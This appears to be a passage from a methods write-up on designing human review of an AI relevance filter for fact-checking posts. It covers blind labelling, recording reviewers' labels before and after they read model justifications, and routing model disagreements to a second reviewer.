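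This workflow is better suited to posts that people will read anyway, such as a test set or a sample of discarded posts. It can't replace a relevance filter, because a person still reads every post.

### What to show reviewers, and when

In any sample used to measure the filter's accuracy, people should label the posts before they see the model's output, which could bias their judgments. The crowd-worker experiment tested this bias directly. None of these studies measured how large it is for professional fact-checkers judging relevance, but avoiding it only requires one person to read a few hundred posts blind.

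Showing the justification after a first judgement has less direct support. The 27 people in Cohen and colleagues' visual puzzle study worked in this order, but no comparison group saw everything at once, so the study doesn't show that the order improves final answers. The clearest advantage of this order is that it records the reviewer's label both before and after they read the justification. Suppose a reviewer's first labels match the model's on 255 of 300 posts, and the reviewer switches to the model's label on another 20 after reading the justifications. The team should report 85% agreement, not 92%. A second person who has seen neither label could then settle the 20 changes, since some will be real corrections and some the result of persuasion. Recording how sure the reviewer was at first would also help. In the puzzle study, each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale lowered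 the odds of switching to the model's answer by about 42%.

The suggestion to send posts on which two models disagree to two people is also an inference, since the check-worthiness workflow used disagreement between a person and a model. The workflow's results are encouraging, though. Of the 73 claims that split all three experts, 53 (73%) had also gone to the judge, compared with 47% of all claims. If two models disagreed on 8% of a 500-post SIMODS sample, the second fact-checker would read those 40 posts and a random sample of the rest.

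A team could also show reviewers the evidence without the label. Highlighted keywords and tagged words helped moderators, and cues that earlier raters had missed helped the participants in the toxicity study. No one has tried this with relevance labels. For the energy company's post about its new wind farm, the software could highlight the claim about 50,000 homes and the line about hiring, and let the reviewer decide which matters more.
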